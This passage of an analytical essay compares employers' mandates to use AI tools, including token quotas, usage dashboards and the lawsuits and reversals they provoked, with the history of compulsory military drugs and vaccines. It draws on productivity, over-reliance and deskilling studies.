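Ethicists worried about this kind of pressure well before people used chatbots at work. In 2008 Henry Greely and colleagues published *Towards responsible use of cognitive-enhancing drugs by the healthy*, the *Nature* commentary that overstated American soldiers' duty to take medication. They argued that competent adults should be free to use such drugs. They also noted that societies already force children to improve their minds by sending them to school, and that employers may insist on qualifications. They asked whether an employer should be able to require a drug as well and, if not, whether competition with enhanced colleagues would force people to take it anyway. They thought workers might want access to enhancement and still need protection from pressure to use it.

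In *When the boss turns pusher*, published that year, Jacob Appel proposed letting adults take the drugs if they wished but forbidding employers and insurers to discriminate against those who did not. He modeled the proposal on a bill, then before Congress, to ban discrimination based on genetic information.

Applied to AI, a law like Appel's would stop Coinbase from firing an engineer for not signing up for AI tools, and would stop Meta from marking someone down for using few tokens. It would not help Ana if Ben used AI and she didn't, because their employer could truthfully say that it paid Ben more for producing more. A law that protected her would have to stop employers from rewarding output, which few workers would want. Appel's proposal deals with requirements, but Greely and colleagues had noted that competition might have the same effect.

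The comparison with drugs also has limits, because Ana can close the program at five o'clock. Education is a closer parallel, since it takes time and changes how people think, and employers may lawfully require it. But education leaves people able to do more by themselves, and years of relying on AI may not.

### What happened when a company ordered doubled output

Whether AI gives workers more to share is partly a factual question, and the best evidence comes from programmers. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging.

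*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target in the tenth month. To estimate AI's contribution, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, allowing for changes among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and reached about 1.5 times its earlier level with continued use. The rest of the increase occurred across all developers at once in early 2026, and the researchers could not establish how much of it was due to AI.

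The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less clear that the order was necessary. Output barely changed when the officer announced the goal, but many people then started using a new AI tool. The order may have worked by getting them to start. Everyone received it on the same day, so no group of colleagues had the same tools without the order for comparison. Offering the tools with good training might have worked as well.

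There were 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review made up for much of this decline. Developers did not later reverse a larger proportion of changes, which is reassuring, but this crude measure would miss many defects. A reviewer who preferred to work without AI would still have received the extra pull requests.

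A larger study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured what developers released as well as what they wrote. It matched AI users among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing and managing code, with similar people a year earlier. With the full range of AI tools, commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 180%, the number of projects developers worked on rose by 50%, and releases of finished software rose by only 30%. Four large app marketplaces had more new apps, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase. The researchers think that human work, such as reviewing and launching software, limits the gains.

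Demirer and colleagues did not study compulsion, and their data leave out software that companies write for internal use. Still, their figures suggest how much the choice of measure could matter to Ana and Ben. If the bonus grew in line with commits, it would rise from 10 to 28, and each would keep 12 after the cost of adopting, though their employer might be paying a large bonus for code that nobody uses. If it grew in line with releases, it would rise to 13, and each would keep 4.5, slightly less than if neither had used AI.

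### Meeting the quota

A requirement can also produce use that helps nobody. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company that required each of about 5,000 employees to send at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant, or about ten each working day. Many more people tried the assistant after the rule came in, but their query counts clustered at the 200-query minimum, and 31% of the queries were repeats or unrelated to work.

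The company then revised its incentives and lowered the target to 100 at different times in different branches, which let the researchers compare branches. The number of queries fell by 30%. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of the decline, and the change in useful queries was not statistically significant. Monthly sales by the sales staff rose by 7%.

This is better evidence about compulsion than the two programmer studies provide, because the strength of the requirement changed while the tool stayed the same. It suggests that the second hundred queries brought the company almost no benefit and may have taken salespeople away from customers. Because the company never dropped the target entirely, the study does not show whether the first hundred were worth requiring.

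### Resentment, concealment and sabotage

Managers tend to think AI is going better than their staff do. Huxiu cites a 2025 survey of 1,600 managers and employees in which 75% of company leaders called the past year's use of AI a success, compared with 45% of employees. Writer, which sells AI software to businesses, sponsored the survey, and half of the respondents were senior executives.

Writer's most widely repeated finding was that 31% of employees admitted to "sabotaging" their company's AI strategy. Its definition of sabotage included refusing to use AI tools or their output. Someone who quietly keeps writing their own reports does no damage, so the figure is weak evidence of how many people do real harm. Writer also sells AI, which gives it an interest in presenting reluctance as a problem that executives need to fix.

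Deliberate damage happens, though the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. One Chinese employee quoted by Huxiu left the AI's mistakes uncorrected because they feared it would learn the job and the company would no longer need a person to do it. The same article mentions workers whose company laid them off after they helped build a reliable AI tool. Workers who expect to lose their jobs this way have a better reason to resist than dislike of new software, and training will not change their minds.

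Concealment is probably more common, with some employees overstating AI's role in their work and others hiding it. Some of the Chinese workers had to pass off plans they had written themselves as AI-generated to get them approved. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees exaggerate how much AI has helped them even when it slows them down. Yet in a 2025 survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG, 57% of employees admitted to hiding their use of AI and presenting its output as their own. KPMG is among the firms that Fortune (2026) lists as tying staff's AI use to their careers or pay, so it is not a neutral sponsor, though it had little to gain from that particular result.

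Employees have a good reason to hide their AI use. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They trusted it 68% of the time if the employee had not used AI and 24% if the employee had. Supervisors did not judge the report's quality, so the difference reflects what they thought of the method. An ambitious employee might therefore benefit from scoring high on the company's AI dashboard while not mentioning AI when submitting work. If many employees do this, the employer can learn very little from the dashboard scores or from what employees say about their AI use.

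### Companies that dropped usage targets

Several companies stopped counting employees' AI use in 2026. Duolingo, the language-learning app company, had announced in April 2025 that it would consider AI use in performance reviews. Its chief executive, Luis von Ahn, dropped the idea a year later (Munis, 2026, *‘I’m not going to force you’*). Amazon removed an internal AI leaderboard, which it said had never been "a formal or approved tool" (Halder, *Amazon Scraps AI Leaderboard After Employees Begin ‘Tokenmaxxing’*). Tokenmaxxing is the industry's word for running up one's AI use to look good. Executives at Uber and Microsoft also turned against it, according to LeadDev.

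Cost was an important reason employers reconsidered their targets for AI use. The Star's *Tech workers maxed out their AI use* (2026) explains that large companies pay for the tokens their employees use on top of subscription fees, and that newer models both cost more and use more tokens. The targets had looked like a cheap way to encourage experiments, but meeting them meant spending more of the company's money. By late July, according to The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026), employers were changing their incentives as the bills arrived.

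Meta reversed course in September, when two executives told engineers that the company would "not use AI adoption dashboards or token counts to evaluate impact". New review guidance removed "usage of AI" as a criterion and accepted results achieved with "AI or other means", as Gizmodo reports. A Meta spokesperson called this a clarification and said the company had always judged people on their contributions (Cornelißen (2026), in *Meta streicht den Tokenzähler aus der Bewertung*). Some employees disagreed, and their account is easier to believe because removing "usage of AI" implies that it had been a criterion.

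The change gives Meta's engineers less freedom than it seems to. According to the same executives, AI agents already assisted with 93% of the company's code changes. An engineer who prefers to write code by hand is no longer marked down for it, but still has to match the speed of colleagues who use AI. Appel's law would have had roughly the same effect, removing the requirement to use AI but not the pressure to keep up with people who do.

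In November 2026 some other employers were still requiring staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a set amount of time on AI platforms, according to a Washington Post report summarised in Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026). The security company Mimecast grades employees on AI but gives them no credit for saving time (Stoller, *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them*, 2026).

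### What workers may lawfully refuse

Most private employees in the United States work "at will", which means an employer may dismiss them for almost any reason that a statute or contract does not forbid. No general law forbids dismissing someone for refusing to use AI, but employees can ask for a reasonable accommodation if a disability makes a tool unusable or if they have a sincere religious objection to using it. Federal labour law also protects most non-managerial employees who protest together about their working conditions, but an employee who refuses alone usually does not have this protection.

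A lawsuit against Meta tests another exception, the right to take protected leave. Twenty-six employees sued in July 2026 over the company's plan to lay off about 8,000 people. They allege that Meta chose whom to dismiss partly from token dashboards and other scores that people on medical, parental or family leave could not build up (Fortune (2026)). Suppose an engineer uses 100 units of AI a month when working, is on leave for three months out of six, and the system divides her total by six. Her score is 50, so she looks half as committed as a colleague who used AI at the same monthly rate but took no leave.

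Meta denies the claims and says human managers made the choices using neutral criteria. On 17 July Judge William Orrick refused the employees emergency relief but said the case raised "serious questions", according to the law firm Holland & Hart. The employees are challenging how the company scored people who were away, so even if they win, Meta could require everyone at work to use AI.

A union contract can go further and bar employers from requiring AI use. Hollywood writers won this protection in 2023 after a strike of nearly five months. Studios could not require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT, but a writer could choose to use it if the studio agreed. This is close to a patient's right to refuse treatment, but winning it took a long strike by people whom studios could not easily replace. The agreement also did not protect writers from having to compete with colleagues who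 worked faster by using AI.

In Germany, employees can act through a works council, an elected body that represents a company's staff. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. In January 2024 a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through private accounts, because the employer could not see what they did with it. A dashboard that ranks named employees by token use would monitor them, so it would clearly need the council's agreement. Cornelißen calls token counters a delicate matter for German employers.

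The council can bargain over what the company records and whether managers may use it in reviews. This right is collective, so an individual employee cannot opt out if the council has accepted the dashboard. Such rules may explain why Accenture left out staff in 12 European countries when it began counting log-ins, although the press reports do not give its reason.

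## What soldiers' experience does and does not predict for AI users

American soldiers usually learned about a pill or vaccine when they were given it, and the arguments about consent came later. Most American employees are closer to this position than to that of German employees, who can bargain over an AI dashboard before managers start using it. Other parts of the military record may therefore apply to American employees too.

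The table compares the main cases. The cost of refusal is the official one, which leaves out what colleagues might think.

| Case | Who decided | Information | Cost of refusal | Evidence at the time | Records | Later redress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSD tests, 1958 | Army researchers | A false purpose | No chance to refuse | Very little | Secret | Supreme Court barred Stanley's suit |
| Go pills, from 1991 | Pilot, with a commander's permission | Little at first, later a written form | Possibly a mission | Long use, simulator trials | Surveys, later pill counts | No ruling on the pills |
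| Nerve-agent pills, 1991 | Pentagon, with an FDA waiver | Usually nothing on side effects | Punishment for disobedience | Animal studies, small safety trials | Almost none | Cause of illness still disputed |
| Botulinum vaccine, 1991 | Central Command made it voluntary | Some heard it was compulsory | Officially none | Use in laboratory workers | Missing or coded | Stricter rules in 1999 |
| Anthrax vaccine, from 1998 | Defense Secretary | Briefings, with mild reactions understated | Confinement or discharge | Good in monkeys, thin in people | Doses tracked, refusals not fully counted | Two confirmed corrections by 2021 |
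| COVID-19 vaccine, 2021–23 | Defense Secretary | Approved product, often with an emergency label | Discharge | Full FDA approval | Good | Offers to return, later with back pay |
| Flu vaccine, 2026 | Defense Secretary, with exceptions for the services | Refusal is free | None outside the excepted groups | Long use, partial protection | Kept for required groups | Too early |
| Brain devices | Researchers and volunteers | Consent process | None known | Small, conflicting trials | Side effects often unreported | Untested |
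| GenAI.mil | Defense Secretary | Banner and optional course | None published | No controlled comparison | Chat histories | None |
| AI in civilian jobs | Executives | Varies | Bonus, promotion or job | Mixed, mostly gathered afterwards | Token and log-in counts | Lawsuit pending, some targets dropped |

The penalties for refusing a vaccine did not match the strength of the evidence for it. Refusing the anthrax vaccine could lead to confinement, although little was known about how well it protected people against inhaled spores. The flu vaccine, which the BMJ says the US military first required in 1945, is now voluntary for most troops.

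### Offers from people who control a career

A voluntary offer might become an obligation whenever it comes from someone who controls the other person's status. The Natick test volunteers fit this idea, since none could recall anyone refusing a study. The pilots whose commanders insisted they carry Dexedrine fit it too.

But there are large exceptions. About half of the American troops offered the anthrax vaccine refused it once it was voluntary, 43% of surveyed fighter pilots took no go pills in the Gulf War, and most new trainees at Lackland declined the flu vaccine. All of them had superiors who controlled their postings, and the Pentagon plainly wanted troops to take the anthrax vaccine. So rank alone doesn't make people comply. They also need a reason to think they will suffer for refusing, as the Natick volunteers had when they heard about being sent to Vietnam.

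This suggests that AI users will respond much more to consequences than to encouragement. If the Pentagon counted AI use in evaluations, the share of personnel using it daily should rise well above today's one in six within a year, even with the same software. If the share barely changed, the prediction would be wrong. The evidence so far fits the prediction. Hegseth announced no penalty and most people did not do what he asked, while employees with a monthly quota of 200 queries tended to send about 200.

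Meta is a harder test because it stopped counting AI use in September 2026. If its engineers keep using as much AI as before, competition between colleagues probably matters more than what managers measure.

### The same product under a different label

Soldiers' right to refuse a product has often depended on its legal category. In 1991, the Pentagon needed a waiver of consent before it could order troops to take pyridostigmine, but it no longer needed one after the FDA approved the drug against soman in 2003. Soldiers gained and lost the right to refuse the anthrax vaccine as judges and regulators changed their view of its licence.

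A vaccine's legal category does not by itself determine whether troops must take it, because commanders don't always compel everything the law allows. The FDA's waiver allowed the military to give the botulinum vaccine without consent, but Central Command made it voluntary because there was not enough for everyone. Hegseth made a fully approved flu vaccine voluntary for most troops.

One prediction from soldiers' experience is that the first general right in American law to refuse AI augmentation at work will cover products that regulators treat as medical devices, such as headsets that stimulate the brain, even if the evidence that chatbots harm their users grows stronger. A statute that let employees refuse any AI tool shown to weaken their skills would prove this wrong. GenAI.mil fits the prediction because the military treats it as equipment and did not have to ask for consent. Hollywood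 writers won a right to refuse ordinary AI software, but they did so through a strike and a contract that covers only their occupation.

### Acting before the evidence is in

Two decisions about vaccinating soldiers followed a real threat. Medical staff began giving the botulinum vaccine a day before the FDA finished its safety tests on the ageing stock. The Pentagon then relied for six years on a short letter to justify compulsory anthrax injections.

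COVID-19 was an emergency too, but the Pentagon waited for full approval before ordering anyone to take a vaccine. The law explains much of the difference, since it let troops refuse the vaccine until it was fully approved. In an emergency, officials seem to act before they have enough evidence when the people who could insist on waiting decide not to, or when nobody has that power.

Usually, nobody outside an organisation can make it wait before requiring staff to use a chatbot. We should therefore expect most large organisations that link careers to AI use to do so before comparing similar staff working with and without it. This prediction would be wrong if most of them had made such a comparison first.

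The civilian cases support the prediction. Before it had trained its engineers to use AI assistants, Coinbase dismissed people for not signing up for them, and the medical-device company set its quota before anyone had measured whether the extra queries helped. GenAI.mil supports the prediction less clearly. A year after its launch, the Pentagon has published no controlled comparison, but it also has not tied individual careers to using it.

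### Plenty of logs, but no baseline

The Gulf War records were so poor that researchers still cannot say how many people took pyridostigmine, let alone whether it made them ill. By contrast, the military knew how many COVID-19 vaccine doses it had given, so its doctors could check whether heart inflammation was more common than expected.

AI produces far better records of use. GenAI.mil keeps chat histories, and companies count tokens. But these records don't show how well people work without the software. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, Fan (2026) argues that usage data cover millions of conversations without testing what anyone has learned, while the experiments that do test learning involve about a thousand people at most. Fan says present data could not show whether AI is eroding skills across the population, and does not claim that it is.

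In five years, the Pentagon will probably know how often a captain used GenAI.mil but not whether the captain's ability to plan without it has improved or declined. It could find out by testing a sample of officers without the tool now and again later. This is already harder than it was, because so many people have used the platform and it is too late to measure what they could do before. New recruits and cadets would make a better sample.

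### Slow repairs

Veterans of the Navy's mustard gas tests waited more than forty years for Congress to approve compensation. James Muhammad waited about sixteen years for the Marine Corps to undo his punishment over the anthrax vaccine. The military was much quicker to offer reinstatement to people discharged over the COVID-19 vaccine, but fewer than 3% have returned.

Courts have sometimes stopped a policy quickly. Judge Sullivan halted compulsory anthrax injections nine months after six people sued, and a Texas judge protected a group of Navy SEALs less than five months after the COVID-19 order. Repairing the damage to people who had already refused took much longer.

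If AI adoption follows the military pattern, employers will drop unpopular rules well before they compensate anyone who lost a job or promotion under them. An employer that reinstated such people within a year of changing its policy would be a counterexample. Duolingo, Amazon and Meta have already backed away from measuring AI use, which is faster than most of the military reversals. Coinbase's chief executive has called his own approach heavy-handed, but that admission does not reinstate anyone who lost a job. Employees who lose skills may have no remedy at all, because they would have to prove both the loss and its cause.

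### Work that grows with the tool

The military evidence that people are given more work once an enhancement lets them do more is weak. The best example is the F-15 squadron that flew the most hours in the Gulf War with the fewest pilots, but its commander denied that go pills had increased the workload. Vaccines provide no evidence either way, because they do not let anyone do more work in a day.

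Civilian AI users provide better evidence. At the software company that ordered its developers to double their output, He and colleagues found that monthly spending on one coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026, while output rose only about 1.7-fold. A company paying twenty times as much for a tool has a strong reason to expect more work from its users.

Some of the pressure comes from the workers themselves. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of Berkeley studied a US technology company for eight months and found that AI "consistently intensified" work (beSpacific, *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work*, 2026). *AI Doesn’t Reduce Work—It Intensifies It* (Willison, 2026) quotes their description of employees who wrote code while AI generated another version, ran several agents at once and returned to tasks they had long put off, partly because they felt they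 had a partner. The research is unfinished and covers only one company, but it suggests that a workload can grow even when no manager has raised a target.

The prediction is that organisations that adopt AI heavily will raise output per person without shortening the working week. It would be false if most of them kept the same targets and let staff go home earlier. It is too soon to tell at GenAI.mil. The Navy purchasing team that estimated it could do the work of a team 30% larger would be a good test. If it has more contracts or fewer people in two years, the gain will have gone to the Navy.

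### The AI memorandum and the vaccine decision

Hegseth made the flu vaccine voluntary four months after telling the whole department to use AI daily. In the Department of War's *Hegseth*, the official account of the vaccine decision, he encourages troops who believe in the vaccine to take it and adds, "But we will not force you." He objected to requiring it "everywhere, in every circumstance, at all times". His AI instruction was nearly as broad, since it expected three million people with very different jobs to use a chatbot every day.

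Calling this hypocrisy isn't quite fair, because ignoring GenAI.mil is not an offence, whereas a sailor who refused the flu vaccine before April was committing one. Hegseth also limited his complaint to "simple medical autonomy", as quoted in NOTUS's *U.S. Military Will No Longer Require Annual Flu Vaccine*, and most people see a difference between an injection and a website.

The procedures differ in a more telling way, because the vaccine memorandum let the services ask for exceptions. A Pentagon spokesman told Task & Purpose that the exceptions rested on "thorough risk assessments" (*All military recruits are once again required to get flu shots*, 2026), and they led to a list of groups for whom vaccination matters most.

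The AI memorandum led to no such list. Nobody had to work out which jobs gain from a chatbot, which gain nothing and which might suffer. The Pentagon could use the vaccine procedure almost unchanged to do this, though it would have less evidence. Doctors at Lackland could count the flu cases, which according to HealthDay put four people in hospital, but a slow decline in lieutenants' ability to write a plan would be much easier to miss.

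### Resigning, switching off and protecting others

The most obvious weakness of the comparison is that civilians can resign over an employer's AI policy, while a soldier who walks out has deserted. Resigning still means losing a salary, and it helps less if every likely employer has the same policy, but losing a bonus is a much lighter penalty than 60 days' confinement.

Civilian employees have at least some choice about staying in a job, as reservists did during the anthrax dispute. Military penalties are therefore a poor guide to how many civilians will comply with an AI rule or how much they will suffer for breaking it. Employees' silence is also a little more informative than that of soldiers who cannot quit, although an engineer who stays at a company with a strict AI policy may still dislike it.

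Protecting other people can also justify overriding a refusal. A recruit who catches influenza can infect a whole barracks, but refusing to use a chatbot usually puts no one else at risk. Some medical tools are exceptions. In one of the colonoscopy trials that Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*, doctors found precancerous growths in 54.8% of patients with AI assistance and 40.4% without. A doctor who refused such a tool would leave patients at greater risk, so the hospital would have a good argument for requiring it. Most office uses of AI lack comparable evidence, and poor use can harm others, as when reviewers receive more code than they can read.

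AI users can switch the software off, an option soldiers don't have after an injection. Whether this option fully protects users depends on how AI affects their judgement while they use it and their abilities after they stop.

### Following wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step and keeps control of the rest. Their three experiments and a small online replication involved 1,372 people, who attempted seven puzzles designed to have an appealing but wrong answer.

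In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give a correct answer on some puzzles, chosen at random, and a confident wrong answer on the others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They were also more confident overall than people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

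When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, 79.8% of their answers followed its advice. Kamienski summarises this as people following incorrect advice nearly 80% of the time, but omits that they consulted the chatbot on only about half of the puzzles. Across all the puzzles with a faulty chatbot, they followed the wrong advice about 42% of the time.

The experiment's results are also less gloomy than its name suggests. Accuracy averaged about 51% across the correct and faulty conditions, so people did slightly better with a chatbot that was wrong half the time than with none. Today's models would rarely fail puzzles like these. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that these structured reasoning tasks don't capture all the ways people use AI, and that relying on it can be sensible. The danger is that the model will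 be wrong and the user won't notice.

Shaw and Nave also tested conditions that resemble a working day. A 30-second limit made people less accurate but did not make them consult the chatbot more. In the third experiment, some participants earned money for correct answers and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected faulty advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the others, but still followed most of it.

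Feedback seems especially important. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 21% of the time and the always-right one 67%. Without feedback, the always-wrong AI persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-right one 38%.

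This is worrying for military users, who may not find out for months, if ever, whether a plan was any good. Training may not be enough to protect them. Sánchez describes a trial in which bad AI advice misled doctors who had taken an AI literacy course, and the Marine Corps' compulsory AI class lasts 45 minutes.

### When the AI is taken away

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested how well people worked without AI after using it briefly. Volunteers, some of them using a chatbot that had the answers, worked through a dozen fraction problems. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Those who had used it solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while those who had worked alone solved 74% and skipped 11%.

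The comparison was not quite fair. The researchers had excluded people who solved very few of the first problems, but weak participants could avoid exclusion by using the chatbot. A second experiment with 585 people fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Most of the loss was among people who had asked the chatbot for answers. Those who had asked for hints did about as well as people without AI. Participants received the same pay however they performed, so someone with a job at stake might give up less readily.

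Professional programmers show a similar loss when they are learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI. The AI company Anthropic reports that those with AI averaged 50% on a later quiz, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill people need to check an AI's work.

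Other experiments found the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay. Students who were allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an unaided test immediately afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Most who used it asked for explanations, and the few who had it write for them lost their advantage. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) reports no harm to later unaided performance and a modest gain for less educated participants, though the follow-up came right after the task.

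Colonoscopy studies covering months of real work conflict on whether using AI weakens doctors' own skills. In a Polish study that Sánchez reviews, the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using it routinely. The study compared two periods without a control group, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 procedures before, during and after using AI, and found no significant drop in detection after it was removed. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error makes a drop as large as the Polish one unlikely. The result for beginners is less certain because three of the seven performed 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Orzeszko,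 Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors trained with AI did better in later procedures, but they studied only six doctors.

Together, these studies make lasting skill loss plausible, particularly for people who are still learning and let AI do the thinking, but they don't establish that it is common. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) links generative AI to a fall in what students retained from maths problems. It argues that calculators had no such effect because they left the reasoning to the student, which may explain why older tools seem less worrying. Employers who count tokens or queries cannot tell whether the use they encourage leaves the reasoning to the employee.

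### Why a brain device would be closer to the pills

Chatbot users can read the advice they get, doubt it and show it to someone else, but an AI-linked device that adjusts brain activity gives its wearer nothing to read. Kamienski compares such a device to autocorrect that sometimes changes what a person meant before they notice. A soldier can consent to wearing the device without being able to follow what it does from moment to moment.

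In the experiments on over-reliance, feedback helped people reject bad advice because they could connect a wrong answer with its source. But a soldier who fires at the wrong target while wearing such a device may be unable to tell whether the device contributed, and so may the investigators.

The device would also share the practical problems of the military drugs. It acts on the body, and its effects may outlast a soldier's service. These problems may remain even if the device stays outside the skull. Moreno, Gross and colleagues (2022), in *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation*, argue that a device worn on the skin may be equivalent to an invasive one if it changes how someone thinks, and they warn of difficulties in returning to civilian life. Regulators would be more likely to treat the device as a medical product than they would a chatbot, so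 the legal right to refuse it might be stronger, at least until it is approved.

These devices may arrive gradually. Kamienski reports that the company Aptima is developing a helmet that uses AI to monitor helicopter pilots' mental state, and expects stimulation to come next. A pilot who agrees to the monitor should be asked again before anyone adds stimulation.

### Safeguards, judged by the record

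Letting service members take a refusal outside the chain of command has worked best when the outsiders could stop the order. The Air Force decided its own members' religious objections to the COVID-19 vaccine and approved very few. Federal judges were far more willing to protect objectors. For AI, an inspector who could suspend an objector's bad evaluation while investigating a complaint would be more useful than a hotline. The inspector would have to keep complaints from commanders, or few people would dare to make them. Some people would abuse the system, as Christopher Washington may have done when he refused his last anthrax injection, but delaying someone's use of a chatbot rarely endangers anyone.

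Offering alternative duties without penalty is practical when few people refuse. In 1990, a military review board thought a company could move an unvaccinated soldier to another post, and Australia later sent soldiers home for refusing the anthrax vaccine but did not discipline them. If half a unit refuses, there may not be enough other posts. With AI, the alternative is often to do the same job without it, which makes the safeguard easier to provide. But a staff officer who is allowed to write a report unaided doesn't have much of an alternative if the deadline allows only the hour that a colleague with AI needs.

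The case for keeping exposure records is the strongest, given the problems caused by their absence in the Gulf War and what doctors could learn from COVID-19 vaccine records. For AI users, the records should include the model, the kind of task and the results of occasional tests without AI. But they would also let superiors see who is avoiding the software, and the lawsuit over Meta's token counts shows why people might object. Researchers should therefore hold the records under rules that bar their use in promotions and dismissals.

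Limits on raised workloads have the least precedent. The French committee recommended one for augmented soldiers, with an exception that wartime commanders could easily invoke. The Navy limited the supply of Dexedrine to a flight or two, but that rule didn't limit how much pilots flew. Such limits may be easier to design for AI-assisted work, because the bottleneck, human review, is visible. At the company that doubled its output, human reviewers checked a smaller share of the changes as the number grew. A sensible limit would tie the amount of AI-assisted work a team may submit to the amount its members have time to check.
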